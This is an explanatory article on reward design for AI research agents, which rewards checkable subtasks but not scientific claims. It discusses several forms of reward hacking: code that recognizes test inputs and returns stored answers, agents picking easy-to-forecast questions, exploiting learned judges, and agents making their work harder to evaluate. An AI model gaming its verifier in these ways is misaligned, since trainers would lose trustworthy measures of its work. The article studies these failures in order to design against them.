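# Rewarding research agents for checkable subtasks but not for their scientific claims

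## What is rewarded and what is left out

A research agent is a language model that plans studies, writes and runs code, and reports findings with little supervision. Developers improve such agents through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A program can score some parts of a study by running the agent's code against tests, comparing a reproduced number with the published one, or checking a prediction against later data. The main scientific conclusion, or headline claim, can seldom be checked this way, because nobody knows the answer to a new question in advance. A split reward scores the checkable parts, called verifiable subtasks, but not the headline claim. The aim is to keep a strong training signal without rewarding the agent for striking findings.

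*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called The AI Scientist. It writes a list of research ideas, each with an experimental plan, and discards those that a literature search shows to be too close to published work. Then it writes code and runs experiments, taking notes after each one, and turns the notes and plots into a conference-style paper. Finally, an Automated Reviewer, which combines five model-written reviews into one decision, grades the paper for soundness, presentation and contribution.

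That last step could serve as a reward for whole papers, though Yamada and colleagues used it to compare versions of their system, not to train one. On papers from 2017 to 2024, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 69%, against 66% for human reviewers in an earlier conference experiment. But it accepted 45% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers. This suggests that an agent trained to get papers past it could often be rewarded for work that a conference would reject, and making a more impressive claim would be one way to earn that reward.

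### How a score changes the agent

A widely used training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The agent makes several complete attempts, or rollouts, at the same task. A verifier, the program or model that decides whether a subtask succeeded, gives each rollout a reward. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ for a group of $G$ rollouts, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

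$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. If $A_i$ is positive, training makes the tokens (word fragments) of that rollout more likely in future; if it is negative, less likely. The method also limits the size of each update and penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage is entirely a matter of how an answer compares with its peers. A reward of 0.7 pushes a rollout up in a weak group and down in a strong one.

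Checkable rewards alone can teach a model a great deal. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per question and a reward that added a score for the correct answer to one for the required format. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers avoided learned reward models for these reasoning tasks because they had observed that models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. However, the correctness score relies on mathematics problems having known answers, which a research agent's final claims lack.

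### The split reward and the claim-swap test

A split reward is a weighted sum of subtask scores:

$$R = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n$$

Each score $s_k$ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. Now separate a rollout into the work $x$ (code, logs, reproduced numbers, recorded forecasts) and the headline claim $c$. The reward is claim-blind if

$$R(x, c) = R(x, c') \quad \text{for any two claims } c \text{ and } c'.$$

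One can test this condition by replacing only the claim in a finished rollout and scoring it again. If the total score changes, the reward is not claim-blind.

For example, an agent might have to find out whether a new method improves a classifier's calibration over a published baseline. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The code is run against 20 unit tests, and the share it passes counts for 0.4 of the reward. Reproducing the baseline's published result within a set tolerance counts for 0.3, all or nothing. The remaining 0.3 is for forecast accuracy. Before the final run, the agent records the probability that the new method will beat the baseline on each of several held-out datasets. The verifier scores these forecasts with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their true beliefs.

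The table shows four invented rollouts. Its last column adds a bonus of 0.5 for any paper that reports an improvement.

| Rollout | Tests | Baseline | Forecasts | Headline claim | Split reward | Advantage | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.80 | does not help | 0.90 | 1.34 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.55 | 1 | 0.60 | helps | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.40 |
| C | 0.65 | 0 | 0.80 | does not help | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 |
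| D | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | helps | 0.30 | −1.34 | −0.20 |

Rollout A earns 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.90. It would earn the same reward and have the same advantage if its conclusion were changed to "the method helps". Under the bonus, B scores higher than A even though B's code fails nearly half its tests, and A could gain 0.5 by changing one sentence. Scoring the forecasts does not indirectly reward the claim, because the agent commits to them before the final run and a confident, correct "no" scores as well as a confident, correct "yes".

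Basic GRPO still affects unscored claims because it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. In the table, for example, training makes A's sentence "the method does not help" a little more likely even though no one scored it. If the agent writes the claim after all the scored work, these effects cancel on average, because the reward for any given body of work is the same whichever conclusion follows. In a small group, they amount to noise. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that rewards individual steps, where a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for the steps that end at or after that token. A claim written after the last scored step would then have an advantage of zero.

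The weights need more care than the formula suggests. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider two rollouts scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. Whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, GRPO gives the rollouts the same advantages, −0.71 and 0.71, so a rollout that meets both requirements is reinforced no more strongly than one that meets a single requirement. They propose normalizing each reward separately before adding, which changes the advantages for totals of 0 and 2 to −1.41 and 1.41. They also found that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it whatever the weights. Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better. In the calibration study, the trainers might credit unit tests only after the baseline reproduces. All these variants remain claim-blind, because they compute the training signal from subtask scores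 alone.

### Two readings of "outside the reward"

On the strict reading, the trainers never score the claim. The calibration example works this way, and only this reading meets the definition of a split reward. Its weakness is that rollout A would lose no reward for claiming an improvement that its own data contradict.

On the looser reading, the trainers score whether the evidence supports the claim but give no credit for a positive or novel result. Suppose they move 0.1 of the weight from unit tests to this check. If A's data show no improvement, the claim "does not help" earns the 0.1 and "helps" does not, so the reward fails the claim-swap test. The reward is still neutral between positive and negative results, because a study that finds an improvement and reports it earns as much as an equally good study that finds none and reports that.

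The looser reading requires a judge. Where no exact check exists, trainers commonly use a rubric judge, a language model that scores work against written criteria. *PaperGym* (2026) applies this approach at scale, converting 20,000 research papers into training tasks for writing research plans. Each task comes from the problem a paper poses, and the judging criteria come from its solution. But a model in training can exploit a learned judge. *DeepSeek-R1* limited its preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in a later training stage, after finding that longer use might lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A support check therefore closes one gap in the reward but may open another, and the choice between the two readings depends on which gap is worse.

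### Where the idea comes from

The argument for rewarding the steps of a piece of work is older than research agents. Stuhlmüller and Byun made it in 2022 in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, written for Ought, the organization behind the research assistant Elicit. They place machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, people break a task into steps they understand and supervise the reasoning directly. At the other, training optimizes the whole system for its final result. They favour supervising the reasoning because many important tasks, such as long-range forecasting and theoretical research, have no outcome to train on, and because a capable system trained on outcome measures will eventually have an incentive to game them.

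A split reward divides research into subtasks, as process supervision does, but doesn't supervise every step of how the work is done. Each subtask has a small outcome reward, because a unit test passes or fails however the agent arrived at the code. Stuhlmüller and Byun recognize such mixtures of process and outcome supervision. They also acknowledge that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any single metric, and that it displaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. Their case therefore includes both the motivation for a split reward and the main worry about it.

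Human science is a closer precedent because journals also reward claims. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Mahoney that is close to a claim-swap test on people. Mahoney randomly assigned referees to versions of one manuscript that had the same introduction and methods but different results and discussions. Referees rated the methods, among other qualities, nearly twice as high when the results were positive. Button and colleagues announced a trial at the journal *BMC Psychology* in which editors and reviewers would first judge a study without seeing its results.

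Registered Reports go further by moving the publication decision ahead of the experiment. Reviewers assess the question and the methods, and the journal then commits to publishing the outcome, provided that the researchers follow the approved protocol and interpret the results in line with the evidence (Chambers and Tzavella, 2021). This condition applies the looser reading to people. Martin Johnson started a prototype of the format at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s, according to *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019). *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report* (Henderson and Chambers, 2022) notes that more than 300 journals offered Registered Reports by 2022. AI research came late to the idea. Gundersen surveyed the top twenty AI journals and found none that supported the format.

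*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 standard psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports, a format in which the direction of the findings doesn't decide publication. Researchers found support for their first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. They chose their own format, so some of the gap may reflect different kinds of hypotheses. Scheel and colleagues consider reduced publication bias, fewer false positives or both a plausible factor. The 52-point gap makes it hard to believe that the incentive to report positive results was harmless.

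How much research a split reward can cover depends on the field. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research (the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how others can evaluate it. Some work improves a clearly defined number. Much of empirical science asks vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was informative, but further experiments and formal methods such as mathematics help to settle them. Conceptual research, including philosophy and futurism, can't rely on either, so people must judge it by thinking and arguing. The calibration study is empirical science with a number attached, so it readily yields three checkable subtasks. A paper on what it means for a system to have goals might yield almost none, leaving little for a split reward to score.

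### Where gaming goes, and what ability remains

An agent that isn't rewarded for its claims still has an incentive to score well on the subtasks. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, argues that scientists who must register their plans in advance can still pursue novelty by choosing designs likely to contradict the existing literature, which moves the gaming from the analysis to the design. The parallel is imperfect because scientists' careers still reward novelty, whereas a split reward would stop rewarding it during training. But an agent could still write code that does little more than pass the tests, copy the baseline's published number, or choose questions whose answers are easy to forecast.

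Agents can also become careless about a claim that isn't scored. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies with existing agents. Reviewers read the agents' code and raw model calls and found no significant reward hacking. The agents began with more marketable claims and gave them up for negative results. Some collaborators objected that settling on a negative result too early resembles reward hacking. The paper's definition excludes it, but the objection matters for a split reward, under which an agent may write "it does not help" simply because that is the quickest sentence to write. When the claim earns no reward, agents could game the subtasks, the choice of study, or a conclusion nobody checks. Incentive models make predictions about which they would game, and training experiments can test those predictions.

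The other question is how this training affects research ability. Good research includes deciding which results matter and what they mean, and no unit test measures that. An agent may acquire this judgement by learning to write sound code, reproduce results and forecast experiments, or it may become an excellent technician without any ideas of its own. Experiments that reward successful ideas provide a comparison for measuring how much research ability remains when trainers stop rewarding the conclusion.

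## What incentive theory predicts about the unrewarded part

The designer of a split reward has much the same problem as a school that pays its teachers by test scores. Standardized tests measure basic skills, but the school also wants teachers to encourage curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over this kind of pay. Supporters argued that it would make teachers work harder. Opponents argued that teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out, and that a fixed wage would be better. Holmstrom and Milgrom model a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure, and use the model to show when each side is right.

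### The teacher's two tasks

Let $e_1$ be the effort that a teacher puts into tested skills and $e_2$ the effort she puts into untested ones. In a simple version of the model, her effort costs her

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e_1^2 + e_2^2 + 2g\,e_1 e_2\right)$$

The number $g$ describes how the tasks affect each other. If $g$ is positive, work on one task makes work on the other harder, perhaps because both use the same hours. If $g$ is negative, work on one makes the other easier, as when a grammar lesson also prepares students to write essays.

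Suppose the teacher cares about both kinds of teaching and gains 1 from each unit of effort, even without a bonus. The school then adds a bonus $b$ for each unit of $e_1$. She chooses the efforts that maximize $(1+b)e_1 + e_2 - C$. At the best choice, one more unit of effort on either task costs exactly what it brings in:

$$e_1 + g e_2 = 1 + b, \qquad e_2 + g e_1 = 1$$

Solving these equations gives

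$$e_1 = \frac{1 + b - g}{1 - g^2}, \qquad e_2 = \frac{1 - g(1+b)}{1 - g^2}$$

The table compares her efforts without a bonus and with a bonus of 0.5.

| $g$ | Tested, no bonus | Untested, no bonus | Tested, with bonus | Untested, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When $g$ is 0.5, the bonus doubles effort on tested skills and halves effort on untested ones. A bonus of 1 would end untested teaching. When $g$ is −0.5, the first bonus raises effort on both. For a research agent, code could correspond to the tested skills and interpretation to the untested ones. Rewarding code would then reduce effort on interpretation if the two compete and increase it if they support each other.

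The result assumes that the teacher has some motive of their own to do untested work. Holmstrom and Milgrom make this assumption, and they point out that it matters more here than in single-task models, because a bonus for one task can displace work that the teacher would have done without pay. If an agent had no inclination to interpret its results carefully, rewarding other tasks would not displace any careful interpretation.

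Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out how large the bonus should be. If the school can measure tested skills exactly, their formula reduces in this example to

$$b^* = B_1 - g B_2$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the school of one more unit of effort on each task. With $g$ at 0.5 and untested skills worth twice as much as tested ones, the best bonus is zero. If untested skills are worth more than that, the formula calls for a penalty on tested work, however accurate the tests are.

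They also consider a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or care. The contractor can shift effort freely between the measured and unmeasured parts of the job, and the job is worth nothing if the unmeasured part gets no effort. Any bonus for punctuality would then draw all effort away from courtesy and care, so the best contract pays a fixed wage.

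The problem comes from the missing measurement rather than from having several tasks. Zuo (2024), in *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments*, studies a version of the model in which the employer has a noisy but unbiased signal for every task. If scaling all efforts up by the same factor raises the cost in a fixed, predictable way, as Zuo assumes, the best linear contract pays for each task in proportion to its true value. A reward for only the checkable subtasks can't do this because it has no signal for the headline claim.

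### Two applications to AI

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this reasoning to reward functions. They compare a reward function to an incomplete contract because designers can't specify everything they want. Fetching coffee, for example, is two tasks: getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. Designers can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but will struggle to reward it for accommodating other drivers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that the reward for speed may have to be weaker than it could be, so that the less reliable reward for cooperative driving has some effect. They add that designers should sometimes leave an easily measured outcome unrewarded.

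This complicates the case for a split reward. Leaving the claim out of the reward removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the trainers must still ask whether each checkable subtask belongs in it. In the calibration study described earlier, unit tests carried a weight of 0.4. That weight could be too high even if the tests were perfect, because debugging might take attention away from the analysis. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue by analogy and don't provide a training experiment that shows how large the effect is.

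Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the argument into theorems. They start from five axioms:

- The quality of a piece of work has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
- The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has finite resources.
- Each new tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the output of one is a suitable input for the other.

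They also assume that the agent acts as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of qualities. Let $w_i$ be the true value of dimension $i$ and $r_i$ its weight in the reward. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's goal, drives the agent's behaviour. An evaluated dimension has an effective weight of $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$, while an unevaluated one has only $(1-\lambda)w_i$.

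Their first proposition is that the agent puts less effort into unevaluated dimensions than the designer would choose, except in limiting cases, and that the designer ends up with worse work. Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable but only one is evaluated, with $w$ and $r$ both 1 and $\lambda$ at 0.5. If quality is the square root of effort, the agent spends 80% of its budget on the evaluated dimension and 20% on the other. Total quality is only about 5% lower than with an even split, which would be best. But sound code is worth little with a wrong interpretation, so the value of a study may be closer to the product of its qualities, which is 20% lower under the same allocation.

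The second proposition is about agents with many tools. If every pair of tools interacts, 5 tools produce at least 15 dimensions of quality and 20 tools produce at least 210. The share of these dimensions that evaluation covers falls towards zero as tools are added, unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. This is a realistic worry for research agents, which may combine literature search, code, statistics and plotting in one study.

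Wang and Huang's first proposition doesn't establish their inference that distortion must keep growing as coverage falls. If the evaluation covered nothing, every effective weight would be $(1-\lambda)w_i$, so the weights would keep their true proportions and the agent would divide its effort correctly, like a teacher on a fixed salary. Distortion comes from rewarding some dimensions and ignoring others, so adding another checkable subtask to a reward that covers only some dimensions can increase the distortion.

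Their model also assumes that quality in each dimension depends only on the effort spent there, which excludes cases where good code helps interpretation. Wang and Huang acknowledge that related dimensions would weaken the result, because effort spent on other dimensions would also improve the unevaluated ones. They report no experiments, so the theorems predict the direction of the effect but not its size in real systems.

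### What a model has instead of effort

A language model doesn't get tired, and trainers needn't compensate it for an uncertain income. Much of Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper concerns the cost of making workers bear risk, which has no obvious counterpart in training. However, the contractor result holds even for a worker who is indifferent to risk, because it requires only that the worker's attention be limited.

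A research agent has limited tokens, time and compute, so the more of a rollout it spends debugging, the less it has left to check whether something else explains its result. Code and interpretation therefore compete within a rollout, as they do when $g$ is positive. Over a long training run, they may support each other, because an agent that learns to write sound code needs fewer tokens to get an experiment working and may better understand what the experiment measured. Rewarding code could therefore harm interpretation within each rollout but improve it over months of training, and the theory doesn't determine which effect is larger.

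Holmstrom and Milgrom show that employers who can't measure a task well can restrict competing activities instead of paying for the task. Schools often lack this option, but a trainer could reserve part of the token budget for analysis and prevent the agent from using it for code. This would guarantee tokens for interpretation, though the agent could still fill them with padding.

The analogy is weakest on motives. In the worked example, the teacher's own motive for untested work stays at 1 whatever the school pays. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that human agents have preferences of their own, whereas designers set the goals of an AI agent. Any tendency a model has to interpret results carefully comes from its earlier training and is stored in the same weights that reinforcement learning then changes. Rewarding subtasks could therefore change the model's motives as well as how it divides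 its effort.

### How training can change an unread claim

Suppose an agent attempts a study eight times, and the verifier checks only whether the code works. Four attempts pass and four fail. GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group, so each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. In three of the passing attempts and one of the failing ones, the agent claims that the method succeeded.

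| | Announces success | Reports a null result |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, advantage +1 | 3 | 1 |
| Fails, advantage −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum of advantages | +2 | −2 |

Announcing success nets +2 and reporting a null result nets −2, although no verifier checked either claim. The lasting effect depends on why success and passing code were correlated.

They may have done so by chance. If the agent announces success half the time whatever its code does, another group of eight is just as likely to net −2. Such pushes cancel on average, as the previous section explained. But no reward corrects the agent after a run of pushes in one direction, so it could drift into a habit of reporting one conclusion.

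The claims may instead change because the work changes. Suppose the agent normally announces success after three-quarters of passing attempts and a quarter of failing ones. The update pushes an unexpected sentence more than an expected one, so in every four passing attempts, the one null result offsets the three announcements of success. The same happens among the failures. But training also makes passing attempts more common, which makes announcements of success more common too. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 75%, the share of rollouts that announce success rises from 50% to 62.5%. This increase is reasonable if working code tends to reveal real improvements, but misleading if the code's quality is unrelated to whether the method helps.

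A third possibility is that the agent settles on its conclusion before doing the scored work. It might write in its plan that the method is sure to succeed and therefore work longer on the code. The optimistic sentence would then help earn the pass, so training would systematically reinforce it.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, derive a related condition for models that report their confidence. In their analysis, training for accuracy also raises confidence whenever correct answers tend to be the more confident ones. The eight rollouts meet this condition if we treat announcing success as a measure of confidence, because the covariance between passing and announcing success is positive, at $3/8 - 1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/8$.

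Trainers can mask the claim's tokens, which means leaving them out of the update. The update then no longer reinforces or discourages the conclusion's wording by chance. Masking also removes a small bias towards brevity. Ma and colleagues divide each rollout's update by its length, so a short conclusion after good work is reinforced slightly more than a long one. Masking doesn't stop the agent from announcing success more often as more of its work passes. It also doesn't cover the earlier reasoning in which the agent decided what to conclude. Trainers could mask that too, but much of it is also needed for the scored work.

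### What shared weights carry over

Training changes the weights that produce a claim, even when the claim is fully masked. The closest experiments concern a model's confidence in its answers, which is simpler than the conclusion of a study but raises the same problem. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require facts from several passages. They rewarded one version only for correct answers and didn't have it state its confidence until they tested it.

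Training changed the model's stated confidence even though it did not target it. On six other datasets, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 afterwards, while its accuracy barely changed. On the task it had trained on, the gap fell from 0.53 to 0.37, while its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. In both settings, the gap after training matches the share of answers the model got wrong, as it would if the model claimed complete confidence in every answer. The smaller gap on the training task therefore probably reflects better answers, not better judgement about them.

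Ma and colleagues found a less uniform effect when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a correctness reward. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five benchmarks, overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 when calculated from token probabilities, but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 when calculated from the confidence figures the model stated in words. So spillover can make a model's statements better or worse on the material it trained on, and Damani and colleagues' results give more reason to worry about unfamiliar material.

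Separating the updates helps. Ma and colleagues rewarded a single model's answer and stated confidence separately, applying each reward only to its own tokens. When they removed this separation, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and calibration error rose from 0.128 to 0.258. But they did reward the confidence tokens, whereas a split reward gives the claim no reward. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) makes the general point that good calibration doesn't emerge from a correctness reward and needs separate training. If the same is true of scientific claims, masking will protect them from some bad influences but won't make them accurate.

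One model could train on the checkable subtasks while a second, without that training, writes the conclusion, so the two kinds of work wouldn't share weights. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar result for human workers. They find that an employer who can divide tasks freely between two people should give one the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the rest, with weaker incentives. They warn that employers can't always separate tasks this way, and research is a hard case because whoever writes the conclusion needs to know what went wrong in the experiments.

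Gaming can also spread between models that don't share weights. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports experiments in which agents that had learned to game coding rewards passed the behaviour to other agents through code and shared memory, even when the source was a small open-weight model and the recipient a stronger closed one. A model that writes conclusions from another agent's code and notes could pick up gaming from them.

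### Five places gaming can go

When an agent isn't rewarded for its scientific claims, exaggerating a conclusion no longer increases its reward. The incentive models and the training effects suggest five other places where problems can appear. Fooling the verifier and choosing easy subtasks increase the reward directly. The other problems can arise because the reward doesn't prevent them.

1. The agent can fool the verifier. Its code might, for example, recognize the test inputs and return stored answers. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will go further and spend resources on making their work harder to evaluate, though they offer only a partial analysis and no proof.

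2. The agent can choose subtasks that are easy to pass. Suppose it picks the datasets for its forecasts, and each forecast scores 1 minus the squared error. An honest forecast of 95% earns 0.95 on average, while an honest forecast of 50% earns 0.75. The agent gains by asking questions with obvious answers, even though the scoring rule works perfectly. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) defines gaming of combined rewards as a property of the total, not of any single score. Trainers who check the tests, the reproduction and the forecasts separately could miss a dull study that does well on all three.

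3. The link from the subtasks to the claim can fail. The code may pass its tests and the baseline may reproduce, yet the comparison may still be unfair because the agent tuned the new method and left the baseline alone. Every score is genuine, but the scores don't support the conclusion. To find the problem, someone has to audit the paper against the code.

4. The claim itself can be false or inflated. The agent may have learned to write impressive conclusions in earlier training, or drifted into the habit because no reward opposed it. A later stage of training could also bring back the incentive, for instance if it rewards answers that readers like.

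5. The agent can neglect work that earns nothing. This isn't gaming in the strict sense, since the agent does honestly what the reward pays for. But it may use its whole budget on tests and forecasts and skip the extra experiment that would rule out another explanation.

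## Rewarding working code and held-out scores

Code is the easiest part of a study to reward, because a computer can run it and record what happens. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, already has many suitable tasks. Each competition provides training data, a description of what to predict, and a grader that scores predictions on held-out data. That grader can serve as the verifier in reinforcement learning.

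Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 12 Kaggle tasks, one at a time. The model wrote a plan and a program, the system ran the program, and the program's score on held-out data was the reward.

### Partial credit for failed programs

A small model learns little from the held-out score at first because many of the programs it writes crash. A program that fails on its first line gets the same reward as one that loads the data, trains a good model and then saves its predictions in the wrong folder, because neither gets a score. Training therefore can't favour the second program. If every program in a batch fails, the model learns nothing from that batch.

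Yang and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. A frozen copy of the original model adds print statements to the agent's program, so that it prints a message such as "loaded data" after each completed step. A text search then counts the messages. A program that fails completely earns −10, and each of seven possible messages adds 0.1. A valid submission earns its actual score, generally between −1 and 1.

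GRPO's group comparison shows the effect, although Yang and colleagues used PPO, a related method that compares each reward with a learned prediction. Suppose three programs fail, with rewards of −10, −9.8 and −9.3. Their advantages are −1.02, −0.34 and 1.36, so training favours the program that got furthest. If a fourth program works and scores 0.6, the four advantages become −0.64, −0.60, −0.49 and 1.73. The differences among the failures nearly disappear, and training mainly favours the working program.

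These scales also limit gaming. An agent that prints "loaded data" without loading anything gains 0.1, while a valid submission gains about 10. Freezing the model that inserts the messages helps too, because a model in training could learn to put them where they prove nothing. Yang and colleagues report that this largely prevented gaming of the partial credit. With partial credit, the best solutions scored 22% higher on average than with ordinary PPO.

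Slow programs caused another problem. Many copies of the agent work in parallel, and quick programs return results first, while slow ones may exceed the time limit. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, if the agent chooses a program with probability $\pi$ and the program takes $\Delta t$ seconds to run, the number of results after $T$ seconds is about

$$n \approx \frac{\pi T}{\Delta t}$$

If the agent is equally likely to choose a 1-second program and a 60-second program, ten minutes yield about 300 results from the first and 5 from the second. The quick program then has 60 times as much influence on training. Multiplying each update by the program's running time corrects for this. The correction assumes that each kind of program gets a fixed share of machine time. If each machine instead drew a new program whenever it finished one, it would complete equal numbers of both, and the correction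 would favour slow programs.

In one example, the agent settled on logistic regression, a fast, simple method, under ordinary training and scored 0.62. With the correction, it found gradient boosting, which takes longer to run, and scored 0.67. The average gain was 3.85%. A research agent's slow program might be a control experiment that rules out another explanation, so a training system can discourage careful work even if the reward ignores speed.

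Partial credit doesn't guarantee that the agent will solve a task as intended. In a competition to find the phrase that conveys a tweet's sentiment, an agent trained without partial credit used no machine learning. It copied the competition's similarity measure into its program and used it to pick the word most similar to the whole tweet. Partial credit wouldn't penalize this program, because a valid submission earns its score regardless of how it was produced.

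### What the 22% gain measures

The trained model's scores were also 22% better on average than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. Claude worked with AIDE, a program that keeps a tree of earlier solutions and prompts the model to improve them. The trained model did better on eight of the eleven tasks where both had scores, and Claude produced no valid submission on the twelfth. On leaf classification, the trained model's error was 0.124 against Claude's 0.436, but on matching phrases from patents it scored only 0.527 against Claude's 0.805.

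Part of the gap comes from failed or poor runs by Claude. On one tabular data task, Claude averaged 0.645 over three runs with a standard error of 0.315, so its scores must have varied widely. GPT-4o scored 0.957 on that task after 100 hours with AIDE, slightly above the trained model's 0.951.

The trained model's figures are also the best of 128 attempts made after training, scored by the same grader that supplied the reward. They measure how far training raised the rewarded score. A second test set, used in neither training nor selection, would better estimate how well the programs work on new data.

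The 22% gain is not evidence that a 3-billion-parameter model can match today's best agents, because the Claude runs date from 2024. Chan and colleagues published those runs with MLE-bench, the benchmark that supplied the 12 tasks, and much stronger models have since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a 2026 comparison by the AI company Prime Intellect, Anthropic's Fable and Opus 5 led whether the company fixed the time, the number of experiments or the amount of text the models could write.

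The age of the Claude baseline doesn't affect the comparison between the small model with and without training. With AIDE but no training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.027 on the tweet task and 0.065 on the patent task. Training raised these scores to 0.596 and 0.527. Yang and colleagues trained on each task separately, so the results show that a reward for working code can teach a model to solve a particular problem, but not that it makes the model a better researcher on other problems.

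### Building tasks from scientific software

Training a more general research agent requires many different tasks. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) creates them from existing scientific software, such as simulations of plasmas and oceans. Experts decide which part of a program to test and how closely its output must match a reference. AI agents then help build the tasks by inserting bugs or removing routines, and the agent being trained has to restore the program's behaviour. The collection contains 2,812 tasks in 64 environments, drawn from 27 codebases.

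Most scientific programs don't need to reproduce every digit. A value $c$ passes against a reference value $r$ if

$$|c - r| \le a + \rho|r|$$

where $a$ is an absolute tolerance and $\rho$ a relative one. With $r$ at 200, $a$ at 0.1 and $\rho$ at 0.01, the answer can differ by up to 2.1. In some simulations, tiny differences grow until no such tolerance is useful. Geng and colleagues then compare averages, distributions or physically conserved quantities instead.

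Their repair score measures improvement over the broken program:

$$r_{\text{repair}} = \max\left(0, \frac{s-f}{1-f}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the submitted program's score and $f$ is the broken program's score. If the broken program already scores 0.8, an agent that changes nothing gets a reward of 0, and one that raises the score to 0.9 gets 0.5. Without this adjustment, an agent that changes nothing could get 0.8.

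On 85 difficult tasks with a one-hour limit, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 solved 67.1%, Opus 5 solved 64.6%, and OpenAI's Astra solved 63.1%, so even strong agents have room to improve. But the training tasks cover a narrow range. Though ScienceIDE defines seven task categories, including discovery and reproduction, all except two of its tasks ask the agent to repair or implement code.

Other developers use verifiers in general-purpose training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. For the largest, the developers used reinforcement learning to train five copies on different kinds of work, such as search, tool use or scientific reasoning, with a verifier scoring the outcomes. They then merged the copies' weights into one model, which retained most of the gains. If one copy had learned to game its verifier, merging could carry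 over that habit too.

Producing tasks in bulk also multiplies the effects of a faulty verifier. ScienceIDE accepts a repair task only if a correct program passes the verifier and the broken version fails. This check catches many errors, but not a mistake that the verifier shares with the reference solution. Suppose the task asks for an answer in metres, but the reference solution returns centimetres and the verifier takes its expected values from that solution. The reference passes and the broken program fails, so the task is accepted, yet the verifier rejects every correct answer and training would reinforce only programs that reproduce the mistake.

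An independent check can expose this kind of error. When an example in the software comes without a reference result, Geng and colleagues test the original program against a published value, a conserved quantity or the way its results converge. They also reviewed failed attempts by Fable and Astra and found that most involved a mismatch with the reference's conventions. Trainers therefore need to distinguish poor scientific work from a reasonable answer that uses a different convention.

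### Why correct code can give a wrong result

Suppose an agent trains a program to detect disease in medical scans, using ten scans from each patient. It randomly assigns 80% of the scans to training and 20% to testing. The code passes unit tests confirming that the proportions are right and that no scan appears in both sets. But most patients have scans in both sets, so the program can score well by recognizing patients from the training set and then fail on new ones.

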